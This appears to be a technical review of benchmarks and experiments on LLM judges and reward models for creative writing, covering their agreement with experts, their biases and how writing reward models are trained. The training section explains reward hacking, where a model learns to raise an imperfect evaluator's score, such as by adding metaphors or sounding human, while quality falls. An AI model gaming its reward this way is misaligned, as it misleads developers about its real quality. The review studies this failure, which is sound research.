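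o3's 4.5-point lead over WQRM doesn't establish that o3 is the better judge of writing. Chance alone could produce a difference that large, because Art or Artifice has only 72 different pairs and Style Mimic has 150. Almost two-thirds of the lead also comes from LM Arena, where the public voted. On Art or Artifice and Style Mimic, the two are nearly level, at about 76% for o3 and 74% for WQRM.

Leaving out LAMP also removes o3's worst result. Professional writers ranked the LAMP paragraphs, and o3 agreed with them only 41.4% of the time, which is below chance. That failure matters when choosing between versions of an AI draft. But WQRM's 72.6% may not carry over to other writing. Its scores correlated only weakly with the slop labels that Shaib and colleagues collected from copy editors on other kinds of text.

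The pairs of two AI stories in Art or Artifice are a small test in which neither detecting AI text nor training on the same collection helps. WQRM got 58 of all 72 pairs right. Even if that includes all 36 pairs with a human story, it got at least 22 of the 36 pairs of AI stories right, or 61%. By the same reasoning, o3 got at least 71% of its judgments on those pairs right. With so few pairs, neither figure is precise, but both suggest some ability to judge quality.

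In Style Mimic, people wrote both texts, so a judge can't choose correctly just by detecting AI writing. The researchers gave 28 MFA students samples of an author's work and had them recreate a paragraph in that author's style from a description of its content. WQRM, o1 and o3 picked the author's paragraph about two-thirds of the time. The OpenAI models may have recognized some of the published passages, though GPT-4o did no better than chance. Skywork picked the students' imitations 66% of the time, so a reward model that picks human text over AI text doesn't necessarily pick the better human text.

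On LM Arena, WQRM did no better than guessing. The reason may be that professional writers and the public have different tastes. In the study of very short stories, the public preferred LLM stories and the experts preferred human ones. Nobody appears to have rerun the full benchmark with judges from 2026, but *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran the LM Arena part with six newer open reward models, whose accuracy was between 53% and 59%. Its own model, trained partly on written human critiques, reached 65%.

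### LitBench and Reddit votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs of stories posted since January 2023, and the training set has 43,827 pairs of older stories.

Vote counts depend on more than quality, so the researchers applied several filters:

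- Each story has at least 10 votes and at least 50 words.
- The two stories' vote counts differ by at least 25%.
- The winner appeared later than the loser, so it didn't win just because readers had more time to vote for it.
- Longer stories win about as often as shorter ones. Before this filter, the longer story won 65% of the time.

To test the filters, Fein and colleagues trained small reward models on data filtered in different ways. A model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing and length filters levelled off at 65% on the test set. Another, trained on about a million pairs with only the timing filter, reached 70% but strongly tended to score longer stories higher. Training on the fully filtered set gave better results with far fewer pairs.

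The best untrained judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 73%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71% and GPT-4.1 70%, while the small Llama 3.1 8B reached 58%. The best trained models reached 78%, including a version of the same small Llama model. It gives each story a score r, and training minimizes

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_winner − r_loser))))

The loss is 0.31 if the winner scores one point higher than the loser and 1.31 if it scores one point lower, so training raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%.

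These figures measure agreement with Reddit voters, not with experts. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, they found that the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke. An editor might value those too, but probably wouldn't rank stories in the same order as the voters did. The researchers acknowledge that people also vote for social reasons and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. Three of the six prompts they tried for the LLM judges asked which story would get more Reddit votes, and they used whichever prompt worked best for each family of models. Some of the judges may therefore have been predicting popularity. The trained models' five-point lead may also come from learning Reddit voters' taste.

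Fein and colleagues also tested whether the trained Llama model could judge AI stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the Llama model picked the best and the worst for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred its top choice 57% of the time and its bottom choice 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Comparing the best and worst of 64 should be easier than comparing two random stories, so 57% is a weak result. One likely reason is that stories by two models differ less in quality than stories by thousands of Reddit users. Disagreement among the workers, who weren't experts, also limits how high the figure could be.

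When Fein and colleagues published LitBench at a conference in March 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still the best untrained judge they tested. Later training has raised the top score slightly. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a reward model that reasons before choosing, apparently on the same test set, since it reports the same 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LitBench does. The six open reward models in the *EnGRICH* study scored between 57% and 70% on LitBench.

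### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which first appeared in October 2025. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, all written by AI models. They cover 51 kinds of writing, from poems and fantasy stories to product reviews and meeting minutes. To test taste alone, the researchers removed texts with serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt, as well as pairs whose texts had very different lengths.

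*Beyond Correctness* used 11 annotators from a professional annotation service, four for English and seven for Chinese. It calls them experts but doesn't describe them as working writers or editors. They passed a test that involved critiquing sample texts, then received eight hours of training. Three annotators scored each text from 0 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 3 (creative and publishable). A pair qualified if at least two of the three favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

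Requiring two of three annotators to agree is a weak rule, because two always agree if all three have a preference. But the differences in score were large. The winning English texts averaged 2.9 and the losing ones 1.6, so most pairs compared a text that the annotators considered publishable with one they considered predictable or formulaic.

| Evaluator | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
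| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro, LLM judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LLM judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus, LLM judge | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| o3, LLM judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |

Standard reward models output only a score, while the three RM-R1 models are reasoning reward models, which write an analysis of both texts before choosing one. Across both languages, the standard reward models averaged 52.7% and the 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, close to guessing.

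Reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, compared with the 52.7% here. *Beyond Correctness* attributes the drop to the removal of errors and length differences. That explanation is plausible, but the two benchmarks also use different texts and annotators. A better test would measure accuracy on the same pairs before and after correcting the errors.

Length differences also remain. The winning English texts average 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A few very long winners account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790 words. A model that prefers longer texts could therefore do better than chance. The study doesn't report how well length alone predicts the winner, so how much any model's success depends on length is unclear.

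The 81.8% is one model's score in one language, although the study's summary presents it as the result for reasoning reward models in general. The three reasoning models average 64.6% over both languages, and another model of the same size and family as the top scorer reached only 56.8% in English. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain the high score, and in LitBench it lowered accuracy. Two of the standard models, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out both sets of English scores raises the standard models' average only to 54.7%.

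*Beyond Correctness* also stresses how unstable the models' accuracy is across genres. AceMath, a reward model built for mathematics, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But judging from the percentages, there were only 11 pairs of poems, so 18.2% means two correct answers. Many of the largest swings come from groups this small.

As an LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the labels on 71% of LitBench's pairs, 46% of the Writing Quality Benchmark's pairs and 49% of WritingPreferenceBench's English pairs. The prompts differed, but differences in the pairs and labels probably explain more of this variation. LitBench contains stories written by people and labeled by public votes. The Writing Quality Benchmark includes many pairs of human and AI texts in which the label always favors the human text, and R1 scored just 31.5% on one set of these, Synthetic Mirror. WritingPreferenceBench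 contains only AI texts, most of them at least competent. The most useful benchmark for a developer is therefore the one whose pairs most resemble the texts the judge will compare.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) reran 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench with newer judges. They presented each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and counted how often a judge reversed its verdict when the order changed.

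When that happens, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on the pair. If f is the share of pairs with a reversal and c is the accuracy on the remaining pairs, then

overall accuracy = f/2 + (1 − f)c

Solving for c distinguishes a judge whose choices are unstable from one whose choices are stable but wrong. The last column shows c, calculated without ties or failed answers.

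| Judge | Overall accuracy | Verdict reversed | Accuracy on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 21.3% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 17.9% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58.4% | 62.0% | 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.9% | 10.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 46.0% | 55% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash reversed its verdict on most pairs but was right on 72% of the rest. A developer could keep only its consistent verdicts and send the other pairs to a person. Kimi K2.6 was the most consistent judge, but its consistent verdicts were right only 57% of the time, so keeping only those would hardly help. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent and inaccurate, although a rubric raised its accuracy to 57.2%.

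With 263 pairs, each overall accuracy could be off by about six points in either direction, so the ranking of the judges is uncertain, but none came close to the 81.8% that the best reasoning reward model scored on the full English set. Stronger models released since this test in June 2026 may do better.

### New comparisons by experts

In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters compared 500 pairs of story continuations, chosen to differ in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and plot coherence. Each screenwriter saw the characters, the story so far and an outline of what should happen next, then picked the better continuation and explained why.

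| Evaluator | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Standard reward model, 32B | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Reasoning reward model, 32B | 68.3% |

The order is the same as in WritingPreferenceBench, with the best reasoning reward model ahead of the LLM judges and the standard reward model last. The reasoning model was trained on more than 4,000 other pairs labelled by screenwriters, so part of its lead may come from fitting their taste, as with WQRM on LAMP. The study doesn't report how often two screenwriters agree. If they agree 65% of the time and all pairs are equally hard, a perfect judge would match one of them about 77% of the time, and 68.3% would be a good result. If they agree 90% of the time, a perfect judge would match one of them about 95% of the time.

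A much smaller comparison suggests that LLM judges are better at checking whether a text follows instructions than at judging its creative quality. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), human reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts without knowing which model wrote them. An LLM judge agreed with the reviewers, counting shared ties, on 63.3% of pairs for instruction following (weighted kappa 0.54) and 40.0% for creative quality (weighted kappa 0.08). Only one reviewer saw each pair, so the low agreement on quality may partly reflect individual taste. The judge gave the same quality verdict on 83% of pairs when the order of the texts changed, so instability doesn't explain the low agreement.

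Experts and LLM judges still disagree about whether human or AI writing is better. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's reviews 2,490. A 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one, so the judge almost never preferred the human reviews. It agreed with the experts more about whether a review covered the expected papers, with a correlation of 0.55.

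## Experiments on what LLM judges reward

An LLM judge that picks GPT-5.2's literature reviews over human ones may be responding to length, headings, tone or something an expert would also admire. Its choices alone can't show which, because texts by different writers differ in many ways. Several groups of researchers have therefore changed one property of a text, or of the prompt around it, and measured how the judge's verdict changed.

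### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five properties: length, structure (bulleted or numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each property, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the property, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, because any rewriting by GPT-4o also makes small changes to the wording.

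Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose between the two versions, and three people voted on each pair. The reward models picked the longer version 60% of the time, while the human majority picked it 34% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The reward models picked lists about 90% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so this is hardly a bias. The LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. The judges also chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

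The reward models apparently didn't distinguish useful jargon from useless jargon, which is a separate problem from choosing jargon too often. If they had picked the jargon version in a random 48% of pairs, they would have disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs, but they disagreed on more than 50%.

The human votes are an unreliable standard, especially on length. The published agreement rate implies that all three voters agreed on only about one length pair in six. Most of the voters were crowd workers, and the researchers voted on vagueness. Some rewrites also changed more than one property. In the study's example of a length pair, which is about exercise, the longer answer adds jargon and a recommendation of 30 minutes a day. All the texts were answers to questions, so the results may not apply to stories or essays.

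Some of the bias may come from the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used a list, people had preferred it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified these slight preferences.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given property and had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected. They trained the reward models to keep preferring the answer people had chosen. With 500 to 1,000 new pairs per property, disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. The changes for length (down 3), structure (up 5) and sycophancy (up 4) could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. They didn't try this training on LLM judges, and nobody appears to have repeated the jargon, sycophancy and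 vagueness tests with judges from 2026.

Length has had more follow-up studies. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges preferred padded answers, Claude slightly preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge chose the longer one at least 88% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports correlations below 0.01 between length and verdict for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other recent judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment, because other faults in long answers can offset a preference for padding. Developers should test their own judge with padded texts, since even the direction of the bias varies between judges.

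### Fitting a linear model to a judge's scores

Researchers can also use linear feature models to help identify how a judge's scoring differs from human marking. They fit one model to the judge's scores and another to human marks for the same texts, then compare the weights.

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) studied psychology essays in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, which the University of Cambridge publicized. They measured 33 features of 608 assignments, reduced the features to six components with principal component analysis, and regressed each set of marks on the components and the student's university. The LLM judges were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the change in marks for a one-unit rise in each of the three components with a clear effect.

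| Component | Human marks | Average of the three LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Lexical richness | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | 0.01 | 0.34 |

The LLMs' marks were about half as spread out as the human marks at two of the three universities, so a weight of 0.84 has more influence on an LLM's ranking than 0.98 has on a human's. The LLMs also rewarded complex sentences. The human markers showed no sign of doing so, but the estimate for them is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.34.

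The components and the university together explained 11% of the variance in the human marks, but 32% to 37% of the variance in each LLM's marks. Random error in the human marks lowers the 11% figure, but it would explain the whole gap only if it were large enough to reduce the marks' reliability to about 0.35. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of British psychology degrees in which two markers' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory units, but agreement was lower in optional ones.

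Such a regression can't prove that an LLM rewards complex sentences themselves, since students who write them may also argue better, but it does suggest which features to vary in an experiment. The LLM average followed most features more closely than the human marks did at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, but not at Nottingham.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) replaces counts with named qualities, such as thesis control, and splits each judge's total score for an essay into scores for those qualities. For the English learners' essays in ELLIPSE, the qualities that several judges shared concerned vocabulary, mechanics and organization. For ASAP 2.0, another essay collection, they mostly concerned argument and structure. Only one judge used each of the qualities that separated essays most, which suggests that judges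 differ in what they emphasize.

### Own text, AI text or better text

Judges may also favour a text because of who or what wrote it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles and then compare their own summaries with those written by people and the other models. The models tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The better a fine-tuned model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

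A judge may score its own text higher because that text is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting an independent judgment of quality from the judge's score for its own text. But a judge might also pick its own worse answer because the question is hard for it, and it would then pick another model's worse answer too.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the reference. Self-preference is then

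Δ = s(own) − s(other)

where each s is the judge's probability of voting for the worse answer. If a judge votes for its own worse answers 40% of the time and for other models' worse answers 35% of the time, Δ is 5 percentage points, not 40.

| Judge and task | s(own) | Δ, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
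| Qwen 2.5 7B, translation | 31.0% | +3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, general instructions | 22.3% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 |

Across all the tests, the control removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference. On news summarization, the task Panickssery and colleagues originally used, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own bad summaries than for other models' bad summaries. Self-preference remained in some cases, including in several larger Qwen models. Two limitations are that other LLMs decided which answer was worse on the open-ended tasks, and that the judges tested date from 2023 to 2025.

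Newer tests also find little self-preference when judges don't know who wrote what. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten LLMs rated sets of story constraints, which have no prose style to recognize, and self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had chosen each set. Telling a judge that a set was its own raised the score, whether or not that was true. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judge coding work by both models. Changing the judge moved the average score by about 4% of the scale, and GPT-5.5 won under both judges. Hiding the author's name is a sensible precaution, though *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or ones that behave similarly.

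A general preference for AI text is harder to rule out. Llama 3.3 70B gave perfect creativity scores to unlabelled AI stories. Tutone and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, but Llama had written none of the stories.

*LitReview Arena* asked 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare anonymous literature reviews on topics they knew. They preferred the human review in 77% of decisive comparisons with AI ones. On overall usefulness, their votes gave human reviews an Elo rating of 1,669 and GPT-5.2's reviews 1,449. An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, reversed this order, giving human reviews 310 and GPT-5.2's 2,490. Self-preference can't explain the reversal, because the judge gave its own reviews only 923.

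The judge was much better at ranking the AI systems against each other. Its ranking of the nine systems has a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' ranking, calculated from the published ratings. Its main error was to rank the human reviews eighth out of ten instead of first. A developer who only wants to compare AI systems might therefore get a good ranking from a judge that is useless for comparing them with people. However, that ranking averages over many reviews, and the judge was much less reliable on individual pairs.

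Some tasks produce no preference for AI text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 LLM judges to choose the version that better matched the named style.

| Labels on the two passages | People choosing the AI version | LLM judges choosing the AI version |
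|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, the judges showed no preference. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 34 points, compared with 14 for people, and neutral labels such as "AI-authored" had a similar effect. A judge can therefore overrate AI text when it is unlabeled and underrate the same text when it is labeled as AI, and removing labels fixes only the underrating.

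### The order of the texts

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 reversed 25% of its choices when they swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-3.5 reversed 58% and Llama 2 reversed 89%. Many newer judges show less bias towards either position. *Reliability without Validity* measured the share of each judge's verdicts that favoured the first text. That share differed from 50% by 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen3 8B.

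A small gap doesn't mean the verdicts are stable. A judge that reverses half its choices will have no gap if it picks the first text in half of those cases and the second in the rest. In *BayesJudge* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash had almost no overall lean towards either position when it compared news summaries. Yet the same model reversed 62% of its verdicts on the pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in *Reliability without Validity*, but in *BayesJudge* it leaned heavily towards whichever summary came second.

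The difficulty of the pairs explains some of this variation. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested small judges, such as GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on human-rated texts, including school essays. The order of the texts mattered mostly when their ratings were similar. Two good drafts of one story are such a pair, so order effects may persist in writing comparisons even if a judge does well on general benchmarks.

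The usual correction for position bias is to run each pair in both orders. This cancels the bias but can't create a preference when the judge has none. In *Judging the Judges*, swapping the order also lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers.

Even when a judge scores one text at a time, the order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a correction for this on the HANNA stories and other texts, using open models such as Qwen3.5 27B. For a five-point scale, the judge scores each text ten times, with the list reordered so that each score appears equally often in each position.

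### Scores that crowd together

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists on AI-generated research ideas that were based on the scientists' own papers. The results therefore concern the merit of ideas, not prose. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research agent based on o4-mini rated the same ideas. Their scores clustered just above the middle of the nine-point scale, and no correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded 0.35. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their scores by only 0.33 points.

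The LLMs also heavily compressed the marks for the psychology essays, even though the models were newer. When two assignments differed by 10 human marks, the LLMs' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 on average. They marked first-class work about 12 marks lower than the human markers did, and work below 50 about 12 marks higher. Some of the difference comes from error in the human marks, since some of the highest were too generous.

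Some crowding is also to be expected from an uncertain judge. If a judge's marks correlate with human marks at r, the marks that minimize squared error have only r times the human spread. At Manchester Metropolitan, the LLM average correlated with human marks at 0.39 and had about 52% of their spread, so it was too spread out to minimize squared error, even though it looked compressed. At Cambridge, the correlation was 0.68 and the spread about 47%, so the marks were too close together.

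This helps explain why stretching the scores had mixed results. Adding 3.9 marks to each of Claude's scores cut its average error from 7.39 to 6.71 marks. Stretching them to match the human spread improved quadratic weighted kappa further, from 0.46 to 0.49, but raised the average error to 7.58. A judge has to rank the essays better to achieve both a high kappa and a low average error.

Prompting didn't solve the problem either. Telling the LLMs how often each grade usually occurs reduced Claude's and Gemini's average errors by about half a mark but didn't help GPT-5.4. Adding a warning against clustering grades in the middle of the scale helped none of them and made Claude worse.

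Averaging the three models was no better than using the best one, because they tended to make the same errors. All three missed in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The true overlap may be smaller, because one unfairly low human mark makes all three models' scores look too high.

### Rubrics, examples and reasoning

Detailed rubrics often help LLM judges only a little. Murugadoss and colleagues gave judges progressively more instruction. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.47 when the prompt named the criterion, but adding a definition and a description of each score made no further difference. Stories were an exception. The judges' average correlation on HANNA rose from 0.23 with a generic prompt to 0.26 with a named criterion and 0.32 with a full rubric. In Corsi and colleagues'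 study, the university's full rubric made no difference to Claude or GPT-5.4 and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks.

Examples can help an LLM judge a lot if they resemble the case at hand. *LitReview Arena* tested LitJudge, which gives the judge expert-judged comparisons of reviews with a similar structure or topic, and research gaps taken from human reviews. The table shows how well each judge's ranking of the systems matched the experts' ranking on overall usefulness.

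| Judge | Without examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The same number of randomly chosen examples raised Qwen's correlation only to 0.63. The large gains may have come mainly from the judges learning that reviews in a human style tend to win, rather than learning to recognize a useful review. Moving only the human reviews in Qwen's original ranking, from eighth to first, would bring the correlation to 0.98. Testing the judges on pairs of AI reviews alone would help separate the two explanations.

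Evidence on whether reasoning helps LLM judges is mixed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama on LLMBar, where a careful reader can find a definite fault in the misleading answer. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking for reasoning reduced self-preference in some models but increased it in several Qwen models. Reasoning seems most likely to help when there is something to check, and there is often much less to check when comparing two competent stories.

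## Training reward models for writing

Training a model to write can involve scoring 100,000 drafts or more, far too many for experts to read, so developers need an automated evaluator. The evaluator's biases do more damage during training than when it ranks existing texts, because the model learns to write whatever the evaluator overrates.

### Why a good ranker can be a bad target

In one common method, a language model writes several drafts for the same prompt and the evaluator scores each one. The training program then calculates

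advantage = score − average score of the drafts for that prompt

and adjusts the model so that drafts with a positive advantage become more likely and drafts with a negative one less likely. If four drafts score 4, 5, 6 and 9, their advantages are −2, −1, 0 and 3, so the last draft has the most influence. It may be excellent, or the evaluator may have overrated it, but the adjustment is the same.

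High scores are usually partly due to error. If scores and quality correlate at 0.50 among the drafts, and both follow a bell curve, the top-scoring draft of 20 will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean in score but only 0.93 in quality. The developer still gets some improvement in quality, but less than the increase in score.

Quality can fall once the model writes texts unlike any that researchers used to test the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator counts metaphors, and a page with m metaphors has a quality of m − m²/10. Beyond five metaphors per page, quality falls while the evaluator's score keeps rising.

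| Metaphors on the page | Evaluator's score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

If an evaluator scores pages by counting metaphors, and quality peaks at five per page, the score can be accurate on existing pages and still be a bad training target. With equal numbers of existing pages containing 0, 1, 2 and 3 metaphors, the count correlates with quality at 0.99, so the evaluator would look nearly perfect in a test on those pages. Training a model to raise the count improves its writing up to five metaphors per page. After that the writing gets worse while the score keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

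### Fitting a reward model to choices or scores

When experts have chosen between two texts, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, which Fein and colleagues used for LitBench. This loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the model's score for the preferred text minus its score for the other text. When experts have scored each text, developers can instead use the squared error, (predicted score − expert score)².

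Squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss penalize different mistakes. Suppose an expert gave two paragraphs a 3 and a 4, and the model gives them a 6 and a 7. The order and the difference are right, so the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31, the same as for the expert's own scores, but the squared error is 9 for each paragraph. Now suppose the expert gave a 5 and a 6, and the model gives 5.5 and 5.4. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.36, but the order is wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.74, which is worse than the 0.69 for giving both paragraphs the same score.

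The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and the scores can't be used to judge whether a draft meets a fixed standard. Training with squared error ties the scores to the experts' rating scale, but the model then also learns any inconsistency in how the experts used that scale.

Bradley-Terry training is also sensitive to wrong labels. Its loss is steepest for pairs that the model orders differently from the label, so a pair with d = −3 has 20 times as much influence on the scores as a pair with d = 3. If a careless voter picked the worse text, training will strongly push a good reward model's scores toward that wrong label.

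### How WQRM learns from edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues used both choices and scores to train WQRM. Their data came from LAMP, which contains 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, each with a professional writer's edited version and a quality score from 1 to 10 for both versions. They set 1,000 of these aside for training, and the procedure had four steps:

1. They turned each paragraph and its edited version into a pair, with the edited version labelled better. The model saw each pair in both orders, so it couldn't learn to favour a position.
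2. They also used each version with its score as a separate example. Each LAMP paragraph therefore gave four examples, or 4,000 in all.
3. ModernBERT-Large, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, converted each paragraph into a vector. For the score examples, a linear formula and a squashing function turned this vector into a number from 1 to 10, and training reduced the squared error.
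4. For the pair examples, the model read both paragraphs together and compared their vectors by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Training reduced the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the right answer.

The pair objective uses cosine similarity rather than the Bradley-Terry loss, which would score each paragraph separately. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so any information about which paragraph is better has to be in the vectors themselves. The vectors can contain this information because ModernBERT processes the two paragraphs together.

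The scores seem to have contributed more than the pairs. On the researchers' benchmark, a model trained only on scores averaged 73.4%, close to the 74.3% of the model trained on both, while one trained only on pairs averaged 67.7%. Unlike a pair, the two scores show how much better the edited text is.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested how WQRM responds to small changes by undoing the professional edits in the test paragraphs and restoring them one at a time. There were about eight edits per paragraph, and each one raised the median score by 0.2, although WQRM had not been trained on partly edited paragraphs. This is encouraging, but a reward model also has to lower its score when an edit makes a paragraph worse, because the model being trained with it will produce many changes that no professional would make.

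Learning from repaired AI drafts also leaves a reward model less able to score the best writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that WQRM hadn't fully learned to reward better human writing. To compare LLMs with authors, they retrained it with an added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by published MFA students, each scored 7.5. They based these scores on the writers' standing, and nobody rated the paragraphs themselves. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and LLMs with short prompts medians of 4.8 to 6.6. Much of that difference could come from learning to tell human text from AI text, so an LLM trained to raise its WQRM score might learn to sound human without writing better.

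### The trial with professional writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues then tested whether WQRM could choose good edits. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each wrote 50 drafts of fiction, non-fiction or product marketing. Versions of the same two models, fine-tuned on LAMP's edits, listed weak passages in each draft and rewrote them. They did this 20 times per draft, and WQRM scored the results.

Nine professional writers, recruited through leading MFA programmes, ranked three versions of each text: the first draft, a random edit and the edit that WQRM scored highest. Three of the nine ranked each set.

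| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| WQRM's choice from 20 edits | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

An average rank of 1.58 means WQRM's choice won about 71% of its comparisons with the other two versions. The comparison with the random edit is the more informative of the two, because both edits came from the same editing model and differ only in how they were chosen. WQRM also influenced the random edit, since the researchers first discarded every edit that it scored below the draft.

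WQRM was more reliable when the scores were further apart. A single writer preferred the higher-scoring of two versions 55% of the time when the scores differed by at most 0.5 points, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than 3 points. With 20 edits of the same draft, the top few scores are probably within half a point of each other, so it hardly matters which of those edits WQRM ranks first. WQRM is probably most useful for avoiding weak edits.

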